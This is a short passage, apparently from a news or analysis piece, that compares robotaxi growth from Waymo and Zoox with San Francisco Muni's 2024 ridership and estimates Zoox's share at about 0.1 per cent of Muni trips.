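Robotaxis haven't stopped people from returning to public transport. Muni, the city's bus, tram and light-rail system, provided 158 million passenger trips in 2024, according to the City of San Francisco. That was 13.5 million more than in 2023, although Waymo was growing quickly. Muni was still recovering from the pandemic, so it might have gained more without Waymo. At its June rate, Zoox would carry about 190,000 passengers a year. If every one of those rides had replaced a Muni trip, Muni would have lost about 0.1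 per cent of its 2024 total.
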